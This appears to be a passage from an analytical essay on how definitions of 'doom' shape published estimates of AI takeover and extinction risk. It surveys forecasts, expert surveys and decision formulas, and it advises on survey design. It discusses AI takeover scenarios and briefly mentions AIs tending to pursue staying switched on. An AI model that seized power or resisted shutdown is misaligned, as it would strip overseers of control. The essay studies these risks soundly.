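*But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that came from Earth. Greenblatt accepts something close to this, so the main question is how likely an AI that takes over is to be completely indifferent. One commenter on his post put the chance that it would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If an AI that doesn't care would kill everyone, the chance of extinction given takeover is at least 85 percent. With Shlegeris's 35 percent chance of takeover, the extinction risk is then about 30 percent instead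 of 9.

Another objection, in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that a small sacrifice in relative terms can be huge in absolute terms. A billionth of the reachable universe might be a galaxy, and an AI with a slight preference for saving the Earth could still prefer the galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of caring, in which the AI will give up a tiny share of whatever it has, however much that is. He added that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. Whether AIs would resemble people in this respect depends on how their preferences form, which is an open question.

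In the same discussion, Greenblatt raised his estimate for something effectively like extinction through industrial expansion from 15 to perhaps 25 percent. If his other figures stay the same, the probability of extinction given takeover rises to about a third, and the combined figure rises from 9 to about 12 percent. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what counts as extinction, so part of the revision reflects how the event is defined rather than what the AIs are expected to do.

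In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects AI to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, which seldom kill about half of those on board. He estimates a 29 percent chance of extinction or of a tiny remnant surviving in zoo-like conditions, an 8 percent chance that an AI kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent.

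Levin concludes from these figures that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. Greenblatt's figure is 50 percent, but the two seem to count different events as takeovers. Levin's result follows if only the first two outcomes count and half of humanity dies in the second, because (29 + 4) / 37 = 0.89. His calculation would then exclude a takeover that killed almost nobody, which Greenblatt would include.

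The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In a comment on *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said that if humanity loses power to AI, the chance that the species lasts beyond 2100 may be 80 percent or more. His scenario is broader than Greenblatt's, since he thinks people would feel pretty fine about most such futures, and his deadline is about two centuries earlier. Both differences would lower his extinction figure even if the two men agreed about everything.

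MacAskill's estimates also vary widely depending on the event. He gives a less than 1 percent chance that something will happen by 2100 to stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, because AIs would go even if people didn't. He gives a more than 50 percent chance that something will happen by then that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation.

### Christiano's figures from 2023

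In 2023 Paul Christiano published an unusually detailed set of guesses about AI risk. Although dated as forecasts, they are still useful for recalculating risk under different values because he estimated several outcomes separately. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that most people die because of a takeover at 11 percent. He gave 9 percent to most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, during the rapid change that AI brings. He gave another 15 percent to other ways of irreversibly ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or people driving themselves crazy.

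The figures for mass death and for ruining the future cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. In the table, a takeover counts as one with survivors if it doesn't kill most people in those ten years.

| Event | Probability | Scorer counts mass death | Scorer also counts takeover | Scorer counts every irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, most people die | 11% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
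| Takeover, most people survive | 11% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other irreversible failure | 15% | No | No | Yes |
| None of these | 54% | No | No | No |
| Total counted | | 20% | 31% | 46% |

Christiano warned that he might say 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next, so the exact totals are not very reliable. But the difference between 20 and 46 percent comes entirely from the choice of which outcomes to count, not from changes in his opinion.

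Someone who accepts half of all takeovers subtracts 11 points from the last total and gets 35 percent. Two people could reach that figure for different reasons. One accepts any takeover in which most people survive. The other accepts any takeover by conscious AIs, whether or not people survive, and expects half of takeovers to be of that kind. The first would fund work to prevent mass killing, and the second would fund research into which AIs are conscious.

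The scorer should check what Christiano meant by takeover before subtracting anything. He was describing a world governed by AIs after people had failed to build ones that "share our values or care a lot about helping us". His 22 percent therefore excludes the benevolent AI ruler that Scott Alexander would accept, so someone who approves of such rulers has nothing to subtract for them. Lena objects even to some benevolent rulers, so she has to add a probability that Christiano didn't provide, and her total could exceed 46 percent.

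### Replacing yes and no with values

Marking events as catastrophes or not treats a mild disappointment like a triumph and a serious loss like a total one. A scorer can avoid this by giving each event a value, with 1 for a good outcome and 0 for an empty universe. The expected loss is the sum, over all events, of each event's probability times the amount by which its value falls short of 1:

expected loss = p₁(1 − v₁) + p₂(1 − v₂) + …

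In this formula, p is an event's probability and v is its value to the scorer.

Omar could apply it to Christiano's list. Suppose he values both kinds of takeover at 0.55, mass death for other reasons at 0.3, other irreversible failures at 0.2, and the remaining futures at 1. His expected loss is 0.22 × 0.45 + 0.09 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.28. If he calls anything worth less than half of a good future a catastrophe, he doesn't count the takeovers, and his p(doom) is 9 + 15 = 24 percent.

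Then he reads a pessimistic book about AI minds and lowers his value for takeovers to 0.45. His p(doom) jumps to 46 percent because both kinds of takeover now fall below the cutoff for doom. His expected loss rises only from 0.28 to 0.30, which reflects much more accurately how little he has changed his mind. Lena agrees with him except that she values takeovers with mass death at 0 and those with survivors at 0.1. Her p(doom) is now the same as his, 46 percent, but her expected loss is 0.39.

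An expected loss of 0.28 doesn't mean a 28 percent probability of anything. Anyone who publishes an expected loss should also publish the values used to calculate it.

### The break-even risk

The same scale can show how much risk a scorer should accept in order to build advanced AI. Let the good outcome be worth 1, not building be worth b, and a future under unaligned AI be worth s, the ratio on which Barnett, Greenblatt and others disagree. If p is the chance that the AI turns out unaligned, building has an expected value of

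(1 − p) × 1 + p × s = 1 − p(1 − s).

Building is worthwhile when this is more than b. Rearranging, for any s below 1, gives a break-even risk of

p* = (1 − b) / (1 − s).

The numerator is what the scorer gains if building goes well, and the denominator is what separates success from failure. With b at 0.9, the results are:

| Value of unaligned AI (s) | Break-even risk (p*) |
|---|---|
| −1 | 5% |
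| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 100% |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether to build AI. If the risk is 15 percent, someone with an s of 0 should refuse and someone with an s of 0.5 should go ahead. As s increases, the highest acceptable risk rises slowly at first and then very fast. Once s is greater than b, the scorer should prefer building AI to not building it, even if the AI is certain to be unaligned.

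The p in this formula is the risk if people build the AI. Shlegeris's 35 percent is the overall chance of a takeover within ten years, which also accounts for the chance that nobody builds a sufficiently powerful system in that time. His estimate of the risk if people do build one must be at least as high, so comparing the 35 percent with p* will make building look safer than he thinks it is.

The value of not building, b, matters as much as s. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If a failed launch kills everyone, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below about 97 percent. The same formula gives this result when s is 0 and b is 40/1,400, or about 0.03. If superintelligence added only 20 years, b would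 be 40/60 and the break-even risk would fall to 33 percent.

That simple model compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances, so that delay can mean building a safer system later. In this version, people should often wait, though usually for less than ten years unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, objects to Bostrom's focusing only on people alive today. Someone who also counts future generations has much more to lose from extinction, and if she expects humanity to do well without superintelligence, her b may be close to 1. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds a similar gap between selfish and shared interests. In that model, risks of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks.

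Analyses that count only human welfare can still reach a different answer from Bostrom's. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) imagine a benevolent planner acting for humankind. Under realistic assumptions about risk aversion, the planner may prefer not to develop the technology at all if the extinction risk can't be brought to zero. As in Chad Jones's model, the result depends heavily on how satisfaction rises with wealth. The planner would accept a risk of extinction only if satisfaction could rise without limit, and a ceiling on satisfaction moves b towards 1 and p* towards 0. Bostrom's basic model instead measures years of life, which makes its good outcome 35 times as good as the alternative.

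People can have a risk threshold without using the formula. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a survey on AI and national security in which 61 percent of respondents put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for pushing to maintain US leadership in AI.

### What reducing the risk is worth

If safety work lowers the chance of unaligned AI by d, the expected value of building rises by d(1 − s), from 1 − p(1 − s) to 1 − (p − d)(1 − s). A research programme that cuts the risk by 2 percentage points is worth 0.02 to someone with an s of 0, 0.01 to someone with an s of 0.5, and 0.002 to someone with an s of 0.9. All three should want the programme if it costs little enough. Only someone with an s of 1 should be indifferent, and someone who thinks unaligned AIs would do better than people should want less safety work.

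Making failure less bad can also help. Raising s by some amount is worth p times that amount. At a risk of 22 percent, work that raised the value of an unaligned future from 0.2 to 0.4 would be worth 0.22 × 0.2 = 0.044. For someone who initially sets s at 0.2, cutting the risk by 5.5 percentage points would have the same benefit.

### Errors in rescoring

The most common way to count something twice is to add the probabilities of events that overlap, which always makes the estimate too high. Christiano's 22 percent for takeover and his 20 percent for mass death add up to 42 percent, but 11 points are included in both, so the correct total is 31 percent.

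Scorers can also count their values twice, which makes AI look too safe. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30 percent, with an s of 0.5 and a b of 0.9. Her break-even risk is 20 percent, so she shouldn't build. But she might cut the 30 percent to 15 because she considers unaligned AI only half as bad as a catastrophe, then decide to build because 15 is below 20. She has used s both to shrink the risk and to raise the threshold. If she uses the 15 percent, she should compare it with 1 − b, which is 10 percent, and she still shouldn't build.

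A less obvious mistake is to change which event is being estimated along with the verdict on it. Growiec and Prettner count it as takeover when people voluntarily give up decision-making power to AI, while Greenblatt excludes power gained through deals that the AIs keep. Multiplying a probability for the broader kind of takeover by Greenblatt's 25 percent chance of extinction given takeover would probably make extinction look too likely, since AIs that keep their promises are presumably less deadly. Using the probability of a narrow event for a broad one makes the risk look too low. If a forecaster gives 5 percent for violent takeover, Lena would be wrong to take that as her total, because it leaves out peaceful takeovers.

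Averaging p(doom) estimates from people who define doom differently can give a figure that is too high under one definition and too low under another. Suppose Ana gives 40 percent to takeover, including 20 percent for takeover with extinction, and counts only extinction as doom. Ben gives 20 percent to takeover, including 4 percent for takeover with extinction, and counts every takeover. Both report a p(doom) of 20 percent, so their average is also 20 percent, although Ana thinks takeover is twice as likely as Ben does and takeover with extinction five times as likely. If both used Ana's definition, the average would be 12 percent, and if both used Ben's, it would be 30 percent.

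It is better to average their forecasts for each event and then apply one set of values. The averages are 30 percent for takeover and 12 percent for extinction. The published 20 percent is too low by Ben's standard and too high by Ana's.

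## What the published surveys asked and how respondents read them

Real surveys include people like the fictional Ana and Ben, who answer the same question with different futures in mind. The clearest evidence comes from February 2026, when leaders of existential risk work filled in a questionnaire before a small meeting, the Summit on Existential Security. One question was "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. Answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with half between 14 and 50 percent.

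### How summit attendees read "disempowerment"

Some respondents explained what they counted as disempowerment. One wouldn't apply the term to a future if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence" on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Reflected preferences are, roughly, what people would want after careful thought. Another took disempowerment to mean that humanity had lost control and that few or none of its values had survived. This person excluded futures in which people deliberately empower a successor species that keeps many of their values, even if AIs then make the decisions.

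Lena would count some of the futures these two left out. The comment about reflected preferences seems to exclude even some futures without biological humans, although the question mentions human extinction.

Another respondent put the probability of extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, but added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. The questionnaire had room for only one number, so anyone who quotes that number as a probability of catastrophe ignores the respondent's distinction between whether disempowerment happens and whether it would be bad. Yet another respondent found disempowerment hard to define, and asked how much control most people have over their time even today.

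How respondents read the question can change their answers a great deal. Suppose an attendee gives 10 percent to a war that kills everyone, 15 percent to a hostile AI takeover and 20 percent to a deliberate handover to AIs that keep human values. The attendee would answer 45 percent if they counted all three, but 25 percent, which is also the survey's median, if they left out the handover.

The question doesn't mention AI, so the 25 percent also includes whatever probability respondents gave to nuclear war or engineered pandemics. It also doesn't specify who would be in power. A dictator who used AI to rule forever would disempower nearly everyone, but one human would still be in charge. Of the 59 attendees, 43 wanted more effort to go into preventing people from seizing power with AI, while on average the group leaned slightly towards less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI.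 Nobody knows how many of them counted a permanent dictatorship as human disempowerment.

The organisers acknowledge that most people who attend such a meeting already think these risks deserve attention. One commenter guessed that the invited group represents about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The median reflects the views of that group and is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

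### What Grace and colleagues asked

The figures that journalists quote most often come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues in October 2023, and published the final paper in October 2025. They randomly gave each researcher one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in cause and deadline.

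| Version | Respondents | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it, at any time | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome as a whole, yet its median was twice as high. Most of that gap arises because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 47 percent of people answer 10 percent or more, the median drops to the next popular answer, 5, but if 51 percent do, the median is 10. That difference of four percentage points could be chance in samples of this size.

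A news article cited a 2022 survey result alongside Evan Hubinger's estimate. That result probably came from the loss-of-control version of the question, which also had a median of 10 percent that year. Only 162 people answered that version.

All three versions leave a decision to the respondent. To apply "similarly permanent and severe", respondents have to compare an outcome with extinction. Some might consider whether humanity has lost as much power as it would by dying out, which is close to a question of fact, while others might consider whether the outcome is as bad as dying out, which is a value judgment. Lena could include rule by a benevolent AI that nobody can remove, while someone who thinks mainly about welfare could exclude it because life under that AI isn't severe.

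Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends it in an *FAQ* from AI Impacts, the organisation that runs the survey. Her team wanted to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity, even if some people are still alive. They tested their questions by having people talk aloud as they answered. But she grants that it isn't clear how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction.

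People who repeat the results often drop the distinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean answer to the 100-year version, 14.4 percent, as "extinction risk". It then lists well-known people's estimates, including Paul Christiano's 46 percent for irreversible failure of any kind, and acknowledges that definitions of doom vary.

### Good and bad in the long run

Nearly all the researchers also answered an explicit question about how good or bad AI's long-run impact on humanity would be. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent probability among five kinds of impact, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

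The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent, and the mean was 9 percent. Sixty-eight percent of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent, the same as in 2016.

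Asking about the impact on *humanity* settles some disagreements but creates another over who counts as humanity. Suppose Omar expects happy AIs to replace people peacefully. He could answer that this is extremely bad for humanity, since no people would be left, and still welcome it. He could also count the AIs as humanity's continuation and answer that the same future is extremely good. Either answer would be honest, but the survey wouldn't show how he had read "humanity".

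The mean for the general version of the extinction question was 16.2 percent, about 7 points higher than the mean for extremely bad outcomes. Those 7 points may represent disempowerment that respondents don't consider extremely bad. But the long-run question also offers four other categories, and people who have to divide 100 percent among categories tend to give something to each. The assumption that human-level machines will exist should push the answers in the opposite direction. Nobody can use the gap to measure how many researchers accept disempowerment without knowing how large these effects are.

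A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* similarly suggested that some answers that seemed to conflict would be consistent if some respondents thought severe disempowerment was good. The commenter withdrew this suggestion after reading the full questions, because some of the difference between the answers seemed to come from the 100-year deadline.

Grace and colleagues more cautiously say that the similar medians might suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or severe disempowerment rather than other disasters. That may be right, but it doesn't show how the probability divides between extinction and disempowerment, which matters most to anyone who would accept one and not the other.

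### Criticism of the survey

Critics have mostly accused the survey of exaggerating the danger. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some ask respondents to assume a level of machine intelligence that not every researcher expects. He also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it because the questions never specify how AI would kill everyone.

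Others object to the sample. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the six venues don't include the main conferences on AI and ethics. She also suspects that busy senior people are less likely to reply. Some critics also note that part of the funding came from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement whose members worry a great deal about AI.

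Grace's replies on the sample are fairly strong. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so people couldn't easily choose to take part because of their views on extinction. About 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so committed worriers didn't produce that figure. She also says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, which leaves little reason to please anyone.

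She has less to say against van Erven. If respondents don't know how the disaster would happen, they also don't know what is left afterwards, so one may picture a plague while another pictures a well-run world in which AIs make the decisions. Describing in each question how the disaster happens would help, but it would also make every outcome narrower.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers an open question in June and July 2024: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They chose this over asking for probabilities, which they think treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Only about 3 percent of the 3,718 written answers concerned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 11 percent, followed by other misuse and misinformation.

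This result is consistent with a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The result also depends on how the people who sorted the answers defined existential risk. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under that heading, but had separate headings for alignment and control (4 percent) and for disempowerment (1 percent). Someone using Bostrom's definition might group many of these answers together. Since one answer could fall under several headings, the three cover at most about 8.4 percent of responses, which is still a small minority but nearly three times the figure in the abstract.

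The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. AI Impacts gives its own response rate as 15 percent and that of O'Donovan and colleagues as 4 percent, but O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. They invited 99,516 people, and the 7.6 percent is the 7,595 who started the survey, while the 4 percent is the 4,260 whose responses were analysed. Both rates are below that of Grace's survey, in which 14 percent of the people invited reached the last question.

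AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 and said the results were coming soon, but studies published in 2026 still use the 2023 figures for comparison. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a more recent survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to show a trend, and wanting to slow down doesn't show which outcome a respondent fears.

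### The same words, other respondents

Other researchers have reused Grace's general question without resolving its ambiguity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered an adapted version. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent and the mean was 50.5 percent, three times the AI researchers' mean.

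Very little of this gap can confidently be attributed to values. People who go to a public event about AI risk are likely to be worried already. The attendees also chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and they answered more than two years later, after much progress in AI. The organisers had added a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded", so respondents were presumably meant to imagine AI development going ahead without restraint. Someone who expects governments to step in could give a much higher answer to that question than to Grace's.

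*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. Each model gave a probability, a range, a short explanation and the most likely main cause. The 10% figure is twice the human researchers' median, but it again combines extinction and severe disempowerment. A model trained on the work of writers who dread AI rule might include futures that a model trained differently would leave out.

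### Two surveys from 2021

In 2021, two surveys of people who research AI risk asked directly about lost value. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, wrote to about 117 people in May, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because of too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent and the mean was about 30. The other asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30 percent and the mean was about 40.

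In a survey with 75 respondents, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. They supplied Bostrom's 2013 definition, which refers to "desirable future development". The median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 23 percent.

The definition can't easily explain why their numbers were lower. It covered more causes than Bensinger's questions did, including deliberate misuse of AI and cases in which people survive but use AI so poorly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. With the same respondents and the same forecasts, it should have produced higher answers. The people involved in the two surveys discussed several other possible explanations:

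- Of the respondents who named an employer, 5 of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. The mean answer from MIRI staff to his question about AI systems' behaviour was 80 percent.
- Bensinger let people enter any probability. The other survey offered a list with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, with the lowest first, which could make low answers seem more normal.
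- Some respondents knew that Bensinger himself thought the risk was high, and may have read an online argument in which he had recently defended that view.
- Bensinger invited people who work on long-term AI topics, while the other team wanted people who had taken the time to form their own view of the risk. The organisations they wrote to also differed.
- Bensinger's survey was much shorter, so it may have attracted busier or less patient people.
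- Some people in the other survey may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction in spite of the definition, and "drastically less" may simply sound more likely.
- With so few respondents, chance could account for part of the gap.

Removing MIRI's five members from the 44 respondents lowers the mean for the question about AI systems' behaviour from about 40 to about 35 percent, which is still well above 23 percent. Their answers can therefore account for some of the gap, but not most of it.

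Respondents also disagreed about what "drastically" meant. Bensinger would call the loss of 10 percent of all reachable galaxies an existential catastrophe, while Toby Ord reserves the term for cases in which very little of humanity's potential remains. One respondent didn't know whether to count a wonderful future that could have been far better, or only something like the destruction of the world, and gave an answer in between.

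One respondent answered 50 percent to the question about AI systems not doing what people intended, but said the answer would be more like 15 percent on the most plausible narrow reading. Read literally, the question could include a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, since the AI systems in that future would never be able to give people what they want. The respondent's forecast was the same under both readings, so the difference of 35 percentage points came from what the question covered.

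### Forecasts of extinction alone

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, left much less to respondents' judgment. It counted humanity as extinct if the population fell below 5,000 by 2100. A future in which people live comfortably under AI rule therefore doesn't count as extinction, whatever anyone thinks of their situation.

The answers still varied widely. Grace and colleagues report that 88 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, gave extinction from AI a median probability of 0.38 percent. The median was 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among experts on existential risk in general. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90 percent of answers from superforecasters and subject experts ran from about one in a million to 37 percent. Hardly any of this variation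 can come from disagreement about which futures are bad.

The way a question is asked can also affect the answers. In another part of the same research, college graduates saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the ordinary way. Grace doubts that this undermines her own results. She says someone who believes the risk is one in a million and wants to enter a whole percentage would naturally choose 0 or 1, not 5.

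To understand the disagreement, the institute later brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, to discuss the question at length. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Neither group moved much towards the other. The definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a collapse that would leave the human population tiny or extremely poor for at least a million years, so again a future in which people prospered under AI rule wouldn't count.

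The concerned group and the sceptics were much closer on a longer and broader question. The concerned group put the chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 40 percent, and the sceptics put it at 30 percent. Most of the original gap seems to be about how soon and how completely things could go wrong, which are matters of fact. But the study had few participants, and it didn't measure how bad they would find a future in which AIs ruled and people were numerous and content.

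The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys a larger group of experts, largely on measurable questions such as how much electricity AI will use. These forecasts can be scored when their dates arrive, but they don't cover whether an outcome would count as a catastrophe.

### A poll on the meaning of doom

A small poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, listed eleven scenarios roughly from worst to mildest and asked people to pick the mildest one they would still call doom. The list ran from a future of mass suffering, through extinction and a thousand humans kept alive on a space station, to a world in which everyone becomes much richer but inequality grows. In between were two bloodless AI takeovers in which the AI stops people from settling space and human welfare rises quickly. The AI runs a surveillance state in one and interferes very little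 in the other.

About 80 percent of the 21 people who answered didn't count disempowerment as doom. The poll's author disagreed, and would count even a gentle takeover as doom because it would greatly reduce the expected value of the long-term future.

On further questions, which 12 or fewer people answered, the median estimate was 15 percent for AI causing mass loss of life and another 15 percent for disempowerment without mass loss of life. A person who gave both estimates would report a p(doom) of 30 percent if they counted peaceful disempowerment as doom and 15 percent if they didn't.

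The respondents were 21 volunteers from one website, so their answers can't be generalized to other people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 60 and 92 percent. The format also assumes that everyone ranks the scenarios in the same order, which the author knew they might not. One reader rejected the middle of the list, arguing that people without power who are in the way of those with power just end up dead. That reader thought a comfortable life under AI rule wouldn't happen, so for them it hardly mattered whether it counted as doom.

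### How much of the spread comes from values

The table applies the wordings to two futures on which scorers disagree. It assumes that AI brought about each of them before any deadline.

| Survey | Median | People live well under permanent AI rule | Conscious AIs peacefully replace people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, 2026 | 25% | Counts if the respondent sees it as disempowerment | Counts, but some respondents may exclude chosen successors |
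| Grace and colleagues, general version | 5% | Counts if the respondent finds it as severe as extinction | Counts, unless the AIs are "human" |
| Grace and colleagues, extremely bad outcomes | 5% | Depends on the respondent's verdict | Depends on what "humanity" includes |
| Bensinger, AI systems' behaviour | 30% | Depends on its value, and on whether people intended it | Depends on its value, and on whether people intended it |
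| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 10% | Depends on what is "desirable" | Depends on what is "desirable" |
| Tournament, superforecasters | 0.38% | Doesn't count | Counts |

The medians can't be compared directly, because the samples, dates and deadlines also differ. Even within one survey, a wide range of answers isn't enough to show why respondents differed. Suppose all 59 summit respondents had shared the same forecast, with a 5 percent chance of extinction, a 90 percent chance of a deliberate handover to AIs that keep human values, and a 5 percent chance of continued human control. Those who counted the handover as a catastrophe would have answered 95 percent, and the rest 5 percent. Their answers would have spanned the same range as the actual ones, even though they agreed about what will happen. But 59 people who agreed on the meaning of every word could also have produced that range if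 their forecasts differed enough.

Respondents who read a question differently don't always have different values. The attendee who excluded a chosen successor species from "disempowerment" may approve of such successors, or may think the word doesn't fit something people choose. Someone who dreads that future could exclude it for the second reason too.

There is good evidence that factual beliefs matter. The tournament's forecasts varied hugely even though the outcome left little room for interpretation. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5 percent of researchers who think human-level AI is inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who don't. In another survey of AI experts, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched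 on. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. That may be because the ideas are frightening, or because people who aren't worried have no reason to read about them.

The evidence about values is much thinner. It consists mainly of a few written comments, one respondent who gave a number for each of two readings of the question, and a poll of 21 people. To work out how much of the spread comes from values, we would need respondents' probabilities for separate events and the same respondents' verdicts on those events, but none of the surveys published both.

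That share probably also differs between groups. Summit attendees spend their working lives on these questions, and some have clearly thought about which successors they would accept. Only about 10 percent of the researchers in Grace's survey had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others may never have considered whether they would mind a peaceful handover, and if so, their answers can hardly reflect a settled view of it.

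## Writing survey and forecasting questions that separate events from values

Anyone who commissions a survey that collects both forecasts and verdicts, or writes questions for a forecasting site, can follow five steps:

1. Describe each event without words such as "good", "desirable" or "potential".
2. Specify who counts as human.
3. Ask for the probabilities of events that can't happen together and that cover every possibility.
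4. Ask separately how good or bad each event would be.
5. Report the results for different scorers as well as for everyone together.

### Describing the events

Question writers can easily build a value judgment into a question without noticing. Metaculus, a site where volunteers make forecasts, asks whether the world will make a "positive transition" to radically smarter AI. A transition counts as positive if widely held moral ideals direct the main influence on history. In a discussion on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one trader multiplied five Metaculus forecasts, including a 50 percent chance of a negative transition, and got a 3.6 percent chance of human extinction by 2030. But Omar and Lena could watch the same transition and disagree about whether it was negative, so the 3.6 percent estimate depends partly on the values of whoever judges the transition.

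Finding a neutral description can be hard. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together, its staff first wanted a definition of catastrophe close to Toby Ord's. They couldn't find satisfactory criteria for an unrecoverable dystopia or for the loss of humanity's potential, so they used extinction and collapse. Ryan Greenblatt told them this covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover, because in most takeovers he expected the economy to grow and some people to survive. To test whether AIs are in control, he suggested asking whether they could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. Omar and Lena could both apply that test, whatever they think of AI rule.

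An easy way to check a draft is to give two people with opposed values ten short invented futures and ask them which of the draft's events have happened in each. If they disagree, the event descriptions need more work.

Adding detail can introduce a different error, because people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. "AIs seize power after a cyberattack on the electricity grid" can't be more likely than "AIs seize power", but it is easier to picture. A commenter on Manifold blamed this fallacy when a market on extinction from any cause traded lower than one on AI wiping out humanity. Question writers can counter it by defining each event with two or three yes-or-no facts instead of a story, and by asking about the broad event before its parts. Someone who has given AI control a 20 percent chance then has only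 20 percentage points to divide among the different kinds.

Detailed scenarios also make results harder to report. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel described three scenarios for AI progress and asked which would best match reality, but its report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. The institute promised a correction after a critic pointed this out. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that the wording matters especially when a report gives results as, for example, a 28 percent chance of slow progress. A detailed scenario could have a 28 percent chance of being the closest of three and almost no chance of happening as written.

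### Who counts as human

Forecasting sites have had to define "human" precisely so that bets can be settled. Manifold's market on extinction before 2030 uses Metaculus's definition, under which humans are biological creatures that are descended through live births from people alive around 2000, or that could have viable offspring with them. AIs and uploaded minds don't count. If even one human is alive anywhere in the observable universe, humanity does not count as extinct.

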